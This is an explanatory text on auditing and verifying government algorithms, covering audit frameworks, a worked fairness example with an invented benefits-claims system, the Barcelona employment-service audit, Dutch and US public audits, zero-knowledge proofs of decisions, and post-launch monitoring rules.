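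The budget office already requires agencies to disclose some information about systems they withhold from the public list. They must publish how many of these systems have waivers, which are recorded decisions to excuse a system from a safeguard, and how many safeguards they waived for each. Agencies could also publish the total number of withheld systems, their general field of use and the legal ground for withholding them. The public could then see that a police force had added a tool since last year, even if the tool's name stayed secret.

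## Auditing a system

A register entry contains what an agency chose to write about its own system. An auditor checks whether the entry is true and measures how the system treats people. An audit has six steps: set the criteria, map the system and the decisions around it, obtain documents and data, test, report, and follow up.

The best-known guides to these steps are for different kinds of auditor. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, wrote *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) for an organisation's own audit team, which examines a product before launch. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), Lam, Davidovic and colleagues at BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, adapted the methods of financial auditing for outside firms. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence*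 (2021) lists 31 good practices, with questions to ask and evidence to collect for each.

### From criteria to follow-up

The auditor starts by writing down what would count as a failure. Lam and colleagues want criteria that are public and that an auditor can judge as met or not met from the evidence, such as "no group's false positive rate is more than 1.25 times another's" rather than "the system treats groups fairly". Raji and colleagues instead measure a product against the organisation's declared ethical principles. Those principles are vaguer, and the paper leaves open how close to parity a result must be. A government auditor should also include legal requirements in the criteria. An audit that took Robodebt's averaging rule as given and checked only whether the software applied it correctly would have passed the scheme.

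Next, the auditor maps the system by interviewing the people who build and use it. Raji and colleagues borrow a technique from aerospace called failure modes and effects analysis. A team lists the ways each part could fail and decides which failures to test first. Their example is software that screens reports of child abuse, where a false alarm can separate a family and a missed case can result in a child's death. For the claims software, the auditor would follow a claim from application to repayment and ask who set the threshold, what the letter to the claimant looks like, and what happens if nobody answers it.

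The third step is to collect documents and data. An internal auditor can make the product team write a missing document, but an outsider should treat the gap as a finding. Experts at a GAO forum recommended giving outside assessors the test results, the record of changes and a copy of the model or its code. Without the record of changes, an auditor cannot tell whether the version under test is the one used for last year's decisions. The auditor also needs a file with one row per case, showing the date, score, group and outcome.

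Lam and colleagues describe two approaches to testing. The auditor can run the tests, or the organisation can run them and submit evidence for the auditor to verify, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. They prefer the second, partly because it costs less and partly because auditors who run their own tests end up judging their own work, but they acknowledge that the first protects better against rubber-stamping. For a benefits agency, that protection seems worth more than the savings, because the agency could otherwise choose only tests that its system passes.

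Raji and colleagues add tests designed to make the system fail. For instance, an auditor could submit pairs of invented claims that differ only in postcode and see whether the scores change.

Lam and colleagues propose that the auditor publish a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion, after the organisation has had a chance to correct factual errors. Their procedure ends with a certificate, whereas the one by Raji and colleagues ends with either a repair plan that the auditors and engineers write together or a decision to abandon the product. A public agency needs the repair plan more than the certificate. The plan should name an official and set a date for each repair, and the auditor should repeat the failed test afterwards.

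### Independence and access

The auditors who can see the most tend to be the least independent:

| Auditor | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own team | Staff, code, training data and unfinished versions | Works for the organisation it audits |
| A paid outside firm | Whatever the client agrees to provide | Depends on the client for its fee |
| A public audit office | Often a legal right to records and interviews | Does not depend on the agency |
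| A journalist or researcher | Often only published records or the system's outputs | Has no ties to the agency |

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the product team, and that their audits can become reputation management. They argue for internal audits because outsiders usually examine a system after launch, when it may already have hurt people. Internal audits also leave records that outsiders can check later.

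Lam and colleagues accept that a client may pay its auditor if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Possible safeguards include a ban on selling the client other services and legal liability for false assurance. Their definition of an audit requires formal access to the system, so it would exclude ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which relied on court records. That definition seems too narrow for government systems, because ProPublica could publish its findings without the vendor's permission, even though it could not inspect the software.

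### Auditing the claims system

Suppose an outside auditor obtains the invented agency's records for a month in which the software flagged 600 of 10,000 claims. A common way to compare two groups is to divide the lower rate by the higher one and treat a result below 0.80 as a warning. The threshold comes from American guidelines on hiring from 1978. Applied to the claims software, it gives these verdicts:

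| Measure | Group A | Group B | Lower ÷ higher | At least 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | No |
| Share not flagged | 95% | 90% | 0.95 | Yes |
| False positive rate | 3.1% | 8.3% | 0.38 | No |
| Precision | 40% | 20% | 0.50 | No |
| Detection rate | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | Yes |

The first two rows describe the same 600 flags. In hiring, selection is good for the person selected, so the usual calculation compares success rates. An agency that copied this method would compare the share of each group that it did not flag, and would pass. It would still pass if it flagged 20% of Group B, four times the rate in Group A, because 80% divided by 95% is 0.84. One of Lam and colleagues' criteria therefore requires an organisation to define which outcome is favourable and justify the choice.

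The false positive rate is the best main criterion here because the system harms people with correct payments by exposing them to an investigation. The rate is 2.7 times as high in Group B, so the software fails on this criterion. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 5.2 percentage points, since its standard error, the usual measure of random variation, is about 0.7 points.

Precision helps the auditor check whether the agency demands equally strong grounds for investigating either group. If it does, investigations should find overpayments about equally often in both. They find them half as often in Group B, which suggests that the agency investigates people in that group on weaker grounds. This evidence isn't conclusive, because precision also depends on how many easy cases each group contains, but the auditor can calculate precision from finished investigations alone.

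The agency might reply that it flags Group B more often because more of its claims are wrong. The auditor cannot settle this from the agency's records, since nobody has examined the 1,800 claims in Group B that the software did not flag. The records would look the same in each of these cases:

| Overpayments missed in Group B | Share of Group B overpaid | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
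| 10 | 2.5% | 80% | 8.2% |
| 40 | 4% | 50% | 8.3% |
| 120 | 8% | 25% | 8.7% |

The false positive rate hardly moves, so the auditor can report it with confidence, but the explanation for it changes. In the first case, overpayments are less common in Group B than in Group A, where the share is 4%, and the agency has no excuse for flagging Group B more. In the last, overpayments are twice as common in Group B as in Group A, and the software misses most of them while flagging too many of the wrong people for investigation.

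Only a random sample of unflagged claims can tell these cases apart. If the auditor checked 900 of the 1,800 and found 20 overpayments, the detection rate in Group B would probably lie between about 43% and 59%. Checking that many claims is a lot of work for one group in one month, but the agency could spread the checks over a year if the software stayed the same.

The auditor should also question the recorded outcomes. Michigan's MiDAS counted unanswered questionnaires as fraud, so precision calculated from its recorded findings would have looked excellent. To check the outcomes, the auditor can have a second investigator decide a sample of closed cases again, without seeing the score, the group or the first decision.

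### The Barcelona employment service

Public employment services also sort people with software, and Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, has opened its records to an outside auditor. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) examines how the agency chooses jobseekers to recommend to employers. Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas.ai, an auditing firm, and the audit was part of an EU-funded research project. The funding terms limited the audit to bias and fairness, so it did not assess privacy, governance or reliability.

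Barcelona Activa uses TalentClue, a commercial platform, to search its database of candidates. An analyst runs the search and writes the shortlist. The audit divided the procedure into seven stages and looked for missing records at each:

| Stage | What happens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer sends a job description | A procedure for spotting requirements that exclude people unfairly |
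| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes over the vacancy | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Search terms | The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords | The keywords |
| 4. Search | TalentClue finds and ranks candidates | The filters used and the ranking method |
| 5. Results | The analyst receives a list of profiles | Any record of who was left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst reviews the profiles and chooses | The reasons |
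| 7. Employer | The employer interviews and hires | Systematic data on what happened |

The filters at stage 4 include sex and age. Because nobody records which filters the analysts use, the auditor could not find out whether they had ever excluded women or older people outright.

The data covered September 2017 to September 2022 and contained about 497,000 entries, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The entries included sex, age, country of origin, education, sector, salary band and type of contract, but not skills, qualifications or work experience. TalentClue's supplier did not disclose its matching method or any fairness tests to the auditor or to Barcelona Activa.

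In the totals, men and women did about equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlisting rates showed larger gaps once the audit broke them down:

| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
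| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

Women did as well as men for the worst-paid and part-time jobs, and worse for the others. The vacancies matched to women also had minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average. Women were at a disadvantage on pay in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, their share instead rose by 4.9 percentage points, from 70.7%.

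Spanish candidates reached the shortlist in 10.27% of entries, compared with 5.80% for candidates from other EU countries and 6.48% for those from outside the EU. Most groups with more education had rates 40% to 42% below those of high school graduates, perhaps because many of the vacancies were for junior jobs. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Their absence might mean that someone removed their records before the audit, a possibility Galdón-Clavell acknowledges.

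Some of the published figures need careful interpretation. Candidates who identified as non-binary or "other" reached the shortlist at a rate of 3.51%, against 11.89% for men. That is 10 of their 285 entries, compared with 34 at the men's rate. But each entry pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so a few people with many entries could account for much of the gap, and the significance test does not appear to allow for this. The audit also reports that Barcelona Activa forwarded none of these candidates to an employer. Even at the rate for Spanish candidates, about 0.5%, the expected number would be only one or two.

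The audit reports that 0.077% of the 242 candidates from outside the EU were forwarded to employers, which is less than one person, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. It also states that 24% of records lack information on gender, but it counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which leaves at most about 17,000 of the 497,000 without it. These errors do not affect the main comparison of men and women by salary and contract, but an auditor who asks for better records should publish the count behind every rate.

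The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Over the same years, the overall rate fell from about 18% to about 9%, which alone would have halved the gap. If the two groups were of similar size, the women's rate rose from about 69% of the men's to about 87%, a real improvement but a smaller one than the drop in percentage points suggests.

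Galdón-Clavell makes four recommendations to organisations that use such systems:

- Collect more complete data on candidates, including qualifications and experience, and record what is missing.
- Keep a record of analysts' search terms and decisions, standardise the names of occupations, and train analysts in discrimination law.
- Let analysts challenge unfair job requirements, and buy only from suppliers that provide documents, test results and data.
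- Monitor the results for each group continuously, with set limits and a procedure for when the system crosses them.

The advice to regulators is to make auditors' access a condition of public contracts and to require organisations to justify their choice of tests, since no fixed procedure suits every system. Regulators should also ensure that suppliers and users share the data needed for monitoring. The advice on monitoring may well be sound, but it would also create work for firms like Eticas.ai.

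### Testing the model and testing the process

Galdón-Clavell presents the Barcelona results as proof that an audit of the model alone would have missed the problem, but they do not quite prove this because nobody tested the model. The even result came from the hiring totals, which reflect all seven stages. Those totals also rest on weak data, because Barcelona Activa does not systematically learn whom employers hire. The audit does show that a total can hide large differences between jobs. However, a simple comparison of shortlisting rates in 2017 would have revealed a large gap without any breakdown.

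The audit also could not establish which stage caused the gaps. Employers may have asked for experience that fewer women had, the platform may have ranked women lower, or analysts may have passed them over. The audit lacked data on qualifications, so it could not rule out that some of the difference reflected how well candidates suited the jobs. Galdón-Clavell therefore describes the gaps as differences in outcome and does not attribute them to any one part of the system.

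The general argument for examining the whole process is still strong, as the claims example shows. Suppose the agency writes to everyone the software flags and stops the payments of those who do not reply within two weeks. Among flagged people whose payments are correct, 10% miss the deadline in Group A and 30% in Group B, where more people have moved house or read the language poorly. The agency then wrongly stops payments to 24 people in Group A and 48 in Group B, which is 0.31% and 2.5% of those with correct payments in each group. Group B's rate of wrongly stopped payments is eight times Group A's, although the software's false positive rate is only 2.7 times as high for Group B.

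If the agency repaired the software so that both groups had a false positive rate of 3.1%, a test of the model would find nothing wrong. But the agency would still wrongly stop payments to 18 people in Group B, or 0.94% of those with correct payments, which is three times the rate in Group A. The remaining gap would come entirely from the letter and the deadline.

The whole process can also be fairer than the software, for example if caseworkers read each file before contacting anyone and discard most of the false flags in Group B. An auditor should therefore measure the groups after every stage to find where a gap opens and what to repair. This requires the agency to record each stage, but Barcelona Activa kept no record of the stages where its analysts used the most judgement.

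### What public auditors have found

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the Dutch government's spending and performance, has gone further than most such bodies in testing individual systems. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it applied its 2021 framework, which covers governance, data and models, privacy and IT security. Three of the nine systems met all the basic requirements. The police had not checked their crime forecasting system for bias, and the office responsible for identity documents could not verify for itself that its software judged passport photographs correctly. The court did not choose the nine systems at random, so the failure rate cannot be generalized to all Dutch government algorithms.

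In 2024 the court surveyed 70 government organisations and counted 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them, and only 5% were in the public algorithm register. The first audit found faults that the agencies could have found themselves, and the survey suggests that many agencies had not looked for such faults.

American auditors have focused on records. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, which uses AI for tasks such as choosing which tax returns to audit. GAO compared the inventories from 2022 to 2025, checked them for empty fields and inconsistent dates, and interviewed officials about systems that seemed to be missing.

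The internal inventory for June 2025 listed 126 active uses of AI, up from 10 in 2022. The agency did not have to publish 65 of them because they were either too sensitive or research. GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked information on whether they were active or what stage they had reached. A tool that looks for insider threats among users of the agency's systems was not listed until June 2025, more than two and a half years after work on it began.

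GAO also found AI systems missing from the inventory. A contractor, ID.me, was using AI to verify taxpayers' identities, and the officials responsible for the contract told GAO they had not known this. The criminal investigation unit had left out several tools that gather online information to build cases, and later said it would add seven uses. Some officials had not realised that the rules applied to AI they bought from contractors. The procurement office had not searched thousands of existing contract documents for AI, although the agency had software, listed in the inventory as AI, that could search the full text of its contracts.

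One dispute concerned a model that the agency first used to choose tax returns for research and later, in two other units, to choose taxpayers for audit. The inventory had one entry for all three uses. GAO wanted separate entries because the risks can differ with each group of taxpayers, but the agency argued that the three uses had similar goals. GAO has the better argument, since an error rate measured on one group may not hold for another.

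Staff cuts explain part of the poor record. The team that oversees AI at the IRS lost more than three quarters of its staff in early 2025 and stopped reviewing the quality of inventory entries. The agency also suspended its central reviews of AI projects in March 2025 and restored them in February 2026 only for some aspects of high-impact uses. It accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include better quality checks and a search of existing contracts. GAO's work took from April 2024 to March 2026, so the inventory it examined was nine months old when it published its findings.

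A second auditor, the inspector general for tax administration, examined the evidence behind the entries. Its September 2026 report covered five cases and found documents describing the tests for only one, according to Bracken (2026) in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Managers said that staff had checked the data in every case but had not prioritized recording the checks. This may be true, but no one can confirm it. The IRS also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after the federal deadline. By then, its AI uses had grown further, into the hundreds, as Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*.

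The Small Business Administration's inspector general reached a similar conclusion the same month. FedScoop reported that the agency had no complete AI strategy, no procedure for identifying high-impact systems, and a governance board that had never met. The agency's inventory also omitted a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans. The agency had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January for a fraud prevention pilot, and announced in July that it was expanding the work.

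Managers told the inspector general that the fraud pilot was not high-impact, although it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. The agency accepted all six recommendations, but accepting them does not by itself reclassify the pilot. The inspector general will close each recommendation only when the agency provides evidence that it has acted on that recommendation.

These American audits found missing systems and missing documents because the auditors could question staff and read internal files. The audits did not measure whether the tax or loan software wrongly flags some groups more than others. An agency could follow every recommendation and still have a system that fails the test in the claims example.

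### New York City's mandatory audits

New York City tried to make that kind of measurement compulsory. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. The auditor must have no part in making or using the software and no financial interest in the companies that do. The employer must publish the ratios of selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

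Lam and colleagues, who have carried out these audits, consider the required calculation too narrow. They added their own criteria on who in the company is responsible for bias and whether the company has assessed the risks. Their clients can choose this stricter audit, but a competitor can comply with the law using the ratios alone.

A study by Wright and colleagues (2024), which Galdón-Clavell cites, looked at 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 5%. Of the published audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.80. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so those without a published report have not necessarily broken it. The good ratios also do not show that hiring software is mostly fair, because an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to decide that the law does not apply.

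The New York state comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff placed test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, three quarters did not reach the right place. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them, so enforcement that relies on their complaints will miss most violations.

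## Proving that the stated rule was applied

An auditor can recalculate a system's error rates, but usually has to trust that the code and records the agency hands over are the ones it used. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes building systems that produce evidence of this as they run, even if the decision rule stays secret.

### What published code leaves open

If an agency publishes its source code, even experts will find it hard to predict what the program will do by reading it. Machine learning makes this harder, because the code may contain only the learning procedure, while the rule that scores people comes from the training data. If the system keeps learning, a published copy may be out of date by the next case.

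Publication also does not prove that the agency ran the published version. American election officials have often used updated voting software instead of the certified version, because they were under pressure to add features or fix bugs.

Kroll and colleagues call their goal procedural regularity, meaning that an agency decides every case under the same announced rules. It has four conditions:

- The agency used the same rule for every decision.
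- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whose cases the rule would decide.
- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- No interested party controlled any random numbers that the rule used.

An agency can meet all four without publishing the rule, as long as it can prove that the rule existed and did not change.

### Commitments and proofs

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The agency takes a file *m* and a long random number *r*, the opening key, and runs both through a public function *H* that turns any data into a short string, *c* = *H*(*m*, *r*). It publishes *c* and keeps *m* and *r* secret. In practice, nobody can work out *m* from *c*, and the agency cannot find a different file that produces the same string. If the agency later reveals *m* and *r*, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches *c*. Without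 the random number, someone could discover an income recorded in the file by trying every plausible figure until one produced the published string.

The agency publishes a commitment to its rule before it decides any cases, in an official gazette or another place that establishes the date. It then commits to the inputs and outcome of each case. But it could still commit to a meaningless file or destroy the key, and nobody would know until a court asked to see the contents. The court could then infer that the contents would have hurt the agency's case, as American courts can when a party destroys evidence, but it still would not know what rule the agency had used.

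A zero-knowledge proof closes this gap. For a rule *R*, an input *x* and an outcome *y*, the agency publishes three commitments, *A*, *B* and *C*, with a proof of this statement:

> The agency knows *R*, *x*, *y* and keys *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ such that *A* = *H*(*R*, *r*₁), *B* = *H*(*x*, *r*₂), *C* = *H*(*y*, *r*₃) and *R*(*x*) = *y*.

Anyone can check the proof without learning *R*, *x* or *y*. In many such systems, the agency's software turns the whole calculation into equations, and the checking program tests them at random points. If the agency had cheated at any step, the proof would almost certainly fail the test. Extra random numbers hide the secret values.

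The agency can also prove facts about the secret rule itself, if a second program can check them. It publishes this program and proves that the rule passes its check. For example, the program could rescore every case with the person's gender changed and confirm that the result stays the same.

### The visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues apply their method to the US diversity visa lottery, through which the State Department grants 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. A computer puts the applicants in each region in random order, and the department takes winners from the top of each list. In the 2012 lottery, the department first announced wrong results because of programming errors and lax management. Some applicants also suspect that the government chooses the winners deliberately, and winners may face reprisals from people who think they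 have secretly helped the United States.

Publishing the program would not settle these doubts. It appears to have taken new random numbers from the operating system each time it ran, so a second run would produce different winners. A dishonest official could rerun it until a friend won, and nobody could tell from the code. Publishing the list of applicants would violate their privacy.

The proposed design uses a seed, a single random number from which the program calculates all the others in a repeatable way. A version of the lottery could work like this:

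1. Long before the draw, the department publishes commitments to its program and to a random number of its own.
2. When applications close, it publishes a commitment to all of them.
3. Independent organisations draw another random number at a public ceremony.
4. The program combines the two numbers into a seed and puts the applicants in order.
5. The department publishes the results, with a proof that the sealed program, applications and seed produced them.

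If at least one of the numbers is truly random and neither party can change its number after seeing the other's, nobody controls the outcome. The order matters because a department that chose its number last could try millions of them and keep the one that gave the result it wanted.

A public draw can still be unfair if it is not done carefully. In 1969, the United States drew birthdays by hand to choose draftees, and statisticians later found that the draw had favoured some months over others. A computerised draw is no safer if nobody can check it. An employee of the association behind the American lottery game Hot Lotto installed software on the machine that drew the numbers and used it to buy winning tickets.

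An official could still cheat in the visa design by adding invented applications and giving away any places those applications won, because committing to a list of applications does not prove that each one came from a real person. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to prevent and point to methods from secure electronic voting.

A benefits agency could use a verifiable random seed to choose which unflagged claims to check. Otherwise it could pick claims it expected to be correct and report that its software missed very little.

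### One claim from the example

Suppose in January the invented benefits agency seals the rule in its claims software, including the code, the weight of each fact and the score above which the software flags a claim. In March the software flags a woman in Group B whose payments are correct. The agency seals her data and the result.

The letter that opens the investigation gives her the data, the result, the keys to both and the proof. She can check them against the January commitment with a free program from a court or a charity. She then knows that the agency committed to its rule two months earlier and that this rule flags a claim with her data, but not why it does. Reading the data may help her more than the proof does, because she can immediately contest any income listed there that she never earned.

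A court can order the agency to hand over the rule and its key. The court's expert can confirm that this is the January rule, read it, and run her claim again with one fact changed at a time. The proof exposes some kinds of cheating and not others:

| What the agency does | Does the proof expose it? |
|---|---|
| Lowers the threshold for her alone | Yes, because the January rule gives a different result |
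| Rewrites the rule after a lawsuit and backdates it | Yes, because the new rule does not match the commitment |
| Alters her income record after the decision | Yes, because the record no longer matches the sealed data |
| Seals a false income before scoring her claim | No, but she can see the error in her own data |
| Writes a condition aimed at her into the January rule | No, but a court that opens the rule can find it |
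| Investigates her although the software did not flag her | Only if every investigation must come with a proof |
| Never scores the claim of an official's relative | Only if outsiders can check that the sealed list of claims is complete |

None of this helps with the unequal error rates. The agency could issue 10,000 valid proofs in March and still wrongly flag a much larger share of Group B than of Group A.

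### Choosing what to prove

Kroll and colleagues state that a consistently applied rule can still be bad policy. They propose building legal requirements into the design, which is difficult because laws are often vague. Legislators may leave a term undefined because they cannot agree on it or cannot foresee every case, and courts then settle its meaning one dispute at a time. But a programmer has to choose a meaning in advance, and the program applies it to everyone.

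They therefore advise lawmakers to state a system's purpose, specify the properties it must have, and require developers to make those properties provable. Laws can also set a date by which an agency must reconsider the software. Computer scientists should not expect a complete specification and should build systems that a court can examine afterwards.

An agency could prove that its software complies with a ban on using nationality. If Dutch law had contained such a ban and required proof of compliance, the tax authority could not have produced that proof for its childcare risk model, which used citizenship as an input. But the invented claims software could comply with a ban of this kind and still have the same gap in false positive rates, because other inputs could stand in for group membership.

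In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to the proposal, law professor Kim (2017) argues that technical tools cannot guarantee fairness because much bias comes from outside the code. For example, if an employer requires its software to treat candidates with the same leadership score alike, the software will still discriminate when biased supervisors gave the scores. Kim concludes that someone has to audit the actual outcomes. Kroll and colleagues are more sceptical of audits because comparing inputs with outputs does not explain why two people got different results. They are right, but an agency can discover a gap in results before it understands the cause, and a proof that the rule ran correctly would not reveal that gap.

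They also disagree about whether American law lets an organisation correct a biased algorithm after it has produced results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because nearly all the promotions would have gone to white candidates. Kroll and colleagues infer that the law may forbid such corrections, so fairness has to be part of the original design. Kim answers that New Haven wronged particular people who had studied for and passed an exam on announced terms. The ruling doesn't stop an employer from changing its method for future applicants, and in 2013 a federal appeals court allowed Buffalo's police department to do so. Kim's reading is more convincing. These are employment cases, but Kim expects the same principles to hold in other fields. If they do, an agency that finds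 a gap after launch could lawfully repair its software.

*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) suggests combining outcome tests with proofs. Its example is software that selects taxpayers for audit. A review board would publish a certification test, such as running the software on a sample of cases to look for bias. Each selected taxpayer would then receive a proof that software which passed the test had made the selection, while the software stayed secret. For the claims system, the board could set a maximum false positive rate for each group. To test for this, it would need a sample of fully investigated claims.

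The same article identifies several risks. A proof run on false data is meaningless, so auditors, contracts or court orders have to establish that the sealed data is genuine. An early commitment makes tampering harder, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. An agency can reduce this problem by sealing each new version of its rule with a date and reason, so the record shows which version was applied in each case.

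Bamberger and colleagues also warn that proofs could lead to excessive secrecy if they are easy to produce. An agency that could safely publish its rule might offer a proof instead, and people who see less of a system have fewer chances to notice errors in it. The Dutch parents who asked which of their information was wrong needed an explanation, such as which receipt was missing. A proof that the software had calculated their risk score correctly would not have given them one.

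### Proofs for larger models

Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the calculation it covers. This hardly matters for a formula with a few dozen inputs, but it does for a language model, which has millions or billions of parameters (the numbers it learned in training). The table gives proving times from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), *zkLLMPoT* (2026) and *DiFR* (2025), which collects earlier results. A token is a word or part of a word.

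| Source | Model | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiFR*, on a general-purpose compiler | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token |
| *DiFR*, on a system called zkLLM | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 803 seconds per pass, plus 986 for the commitment |
| *Towards Verifiable AI*, on zkLLM | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2, three sizes | 0.1–0.8 billion | 104–526 seconds for 16 tokens |
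| *zkLLMPoT* | Four model families | 0.125–13 billion | 16–131 seconds for 512 tokens |

These times do not form a single trend, because the teams used different equipment and proved different things. The GPT-2 tests ran on ordinary processors, and *zkLLMPoT* proves facts about a model's training. The *zkLLMPoT* times rose only 8.3-fold as the models grew 104-fold, which is encouraging for larger models. Other papers split the proof into parts. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work at once, and *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) splits large matrices into blocks and merges the proofs into one.

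*DiFR* calls such proofs impractical for everyday use of language models, because proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take about 18 days, plus 23 days for the commitments. But scoring a claim may take only one pass through the model, whereas writing a long answer takes one pass per token. At 388 seconds per proof, the invented agency could prove 10,000 scores in 45 days on one machine, so two machines could keep up. Proving only the 600 flags would take less than three days, but then the agency could not show that it had scored everyone else by the same rule.

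Proof systems usually work with whole numbers, so developers round a model's parameters before proving anything about it. The rounded model can give a slightly different score, which could change the result for a claim near the threshold. An agency should therefore use the rounded version for its real decisions too.

*FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) proves a limit on a model's unfairness without revealing the model. It calculates the limit from the model's parameters and summary information about its inputs, then proves that calculation. This is much faster than the usual method of proving fairness on a set of test cases, which requires a separate proof for every case. The method covers logistic regression, a common scoring formula, and deep neural networks. The result depends on the summary matching the people the agency actually scores. The summary also does not show which claims were overpaid,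 so the proof alone cannot establish that false positive rates are equal.

### Government use and simpler logs

There appears to be no published case of a government proving its own decisions about individuals in this way. In most known projects, citizens prove facts to the state instead. Estonia offered €5,000 to buyers of electric cars who drove at least 80,000 kilometres within four years, at least 80% of that distance inside the country. Galois' *Bringing Zero Knowledge Proofs to the Masses* describes the American company's work with the Estonian firm Cybernetica on using zero-knowledge proofs for such claims, so that drivers would not have to hand over their travel records. Cybernetica's *New open-source toolkit for zero knowledge proofs in e-governance released* describes free software for similar uses, such as proving that an applicant is an adult without disclosing a date of birth.

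Hauser, Hanson and Dworaczyk (2026) report in *Don't Take My Word For It*, a magazine article from the consultancy Booz Allen, that US federal pilots are under way. They list verifiable AI among the technology's uses, but Booz Allen works for the government and has an interest in describing the technology as ready.

Most agencies could start with a tamper-evident log, which is much simpler. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so a change to an old entry alters every later code. The agency sends the newest code to a court or audit office each day. If the agency later rewrites March's decisions, its codes will no longer match the ones it sent in March. It can still enter false data when it first records a decision.

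A variant called a hash tree combines the codes in pairs until one is left, which the agency publishes. With 10,000 claims, a claimant needs 14 other codes, less than half a kilobyte, to confirm that the log contains their claim. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* combines zero-knowledge proofs with records that nobody can backdate, so the public can check secret records against secret rules. Its scheme also makes an agency account for deletions.

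*Towards Verifiable AI* offers a compromise for neural networks. Its software commits to every step of a model's calculation in about six milliseconds, then reveals the values along one path through the network. Checking those values takes about 12 milliseconds, but it covers only part of the calculation and discloses some of the model's parameters. This may be acceptable when an audit office does the checking, but less so when anyone can request a check.

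An auditor has to open the sealed rule and rerun the logged claims to prove that the outcome followed from the rule, because the log alone cannot show this. Rerunning the claims is quick for a simple scoring formula. Claimants must then trust the auditor, who also sees the confidential material. This is usually reasonable for a benefits agency, since public audit offices can often see the files already. The log can also include what staff did after the software flagged a claim, such as when they stopped a payment and who approved it.

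## Monitoring fairness automatically after launch

An agency can apply the same rule for years, and prove that it did, while the results become less fair because the applicants, the economy or the staff have changed. To notice this, someone has to keep measuring the results after launch, either through periodic reviews by staff or through continuous monitoring.

### What the rules require

Vought's memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to conduct testing and periodic human review of high-impact AI "where feasible". Agencies must look for changes in the system, its data or its use, and for harm to its performance and security, including anything that may violate privacy or civil rights law. The memorandum does not specify a fairness measure, a frequency or a limit, so an agency could probably comply by having two employees read a sample of cases once a year. It also requires the larger agencies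 to plan infrastructure for "continuous monitoring", but does not specify what to monitor.

Under the EU's AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still complies with the Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*, amended text). The agencies that use the system hold much of this data, but the article states only that they "may" provide it, and it exempts the sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities. The original Act provided for a binding template for suppliers' monitoring plans, but since the 2026 amendments the Commission only has to issue guidance with a template, by 2 September 2027.

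Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*, an online copy of that part of the Act, sets out the agency's own duties. From 2 December 2027, an agency must monitor a listed system "on the basis of the instructions for use", keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and alert the supplier and the regulator if the system may be dangerous. The agency must therefore compare error rates between groups every month if the supplier's instructions call for it, but it can comply without ever comparing groups if they cover only crashes and response times.

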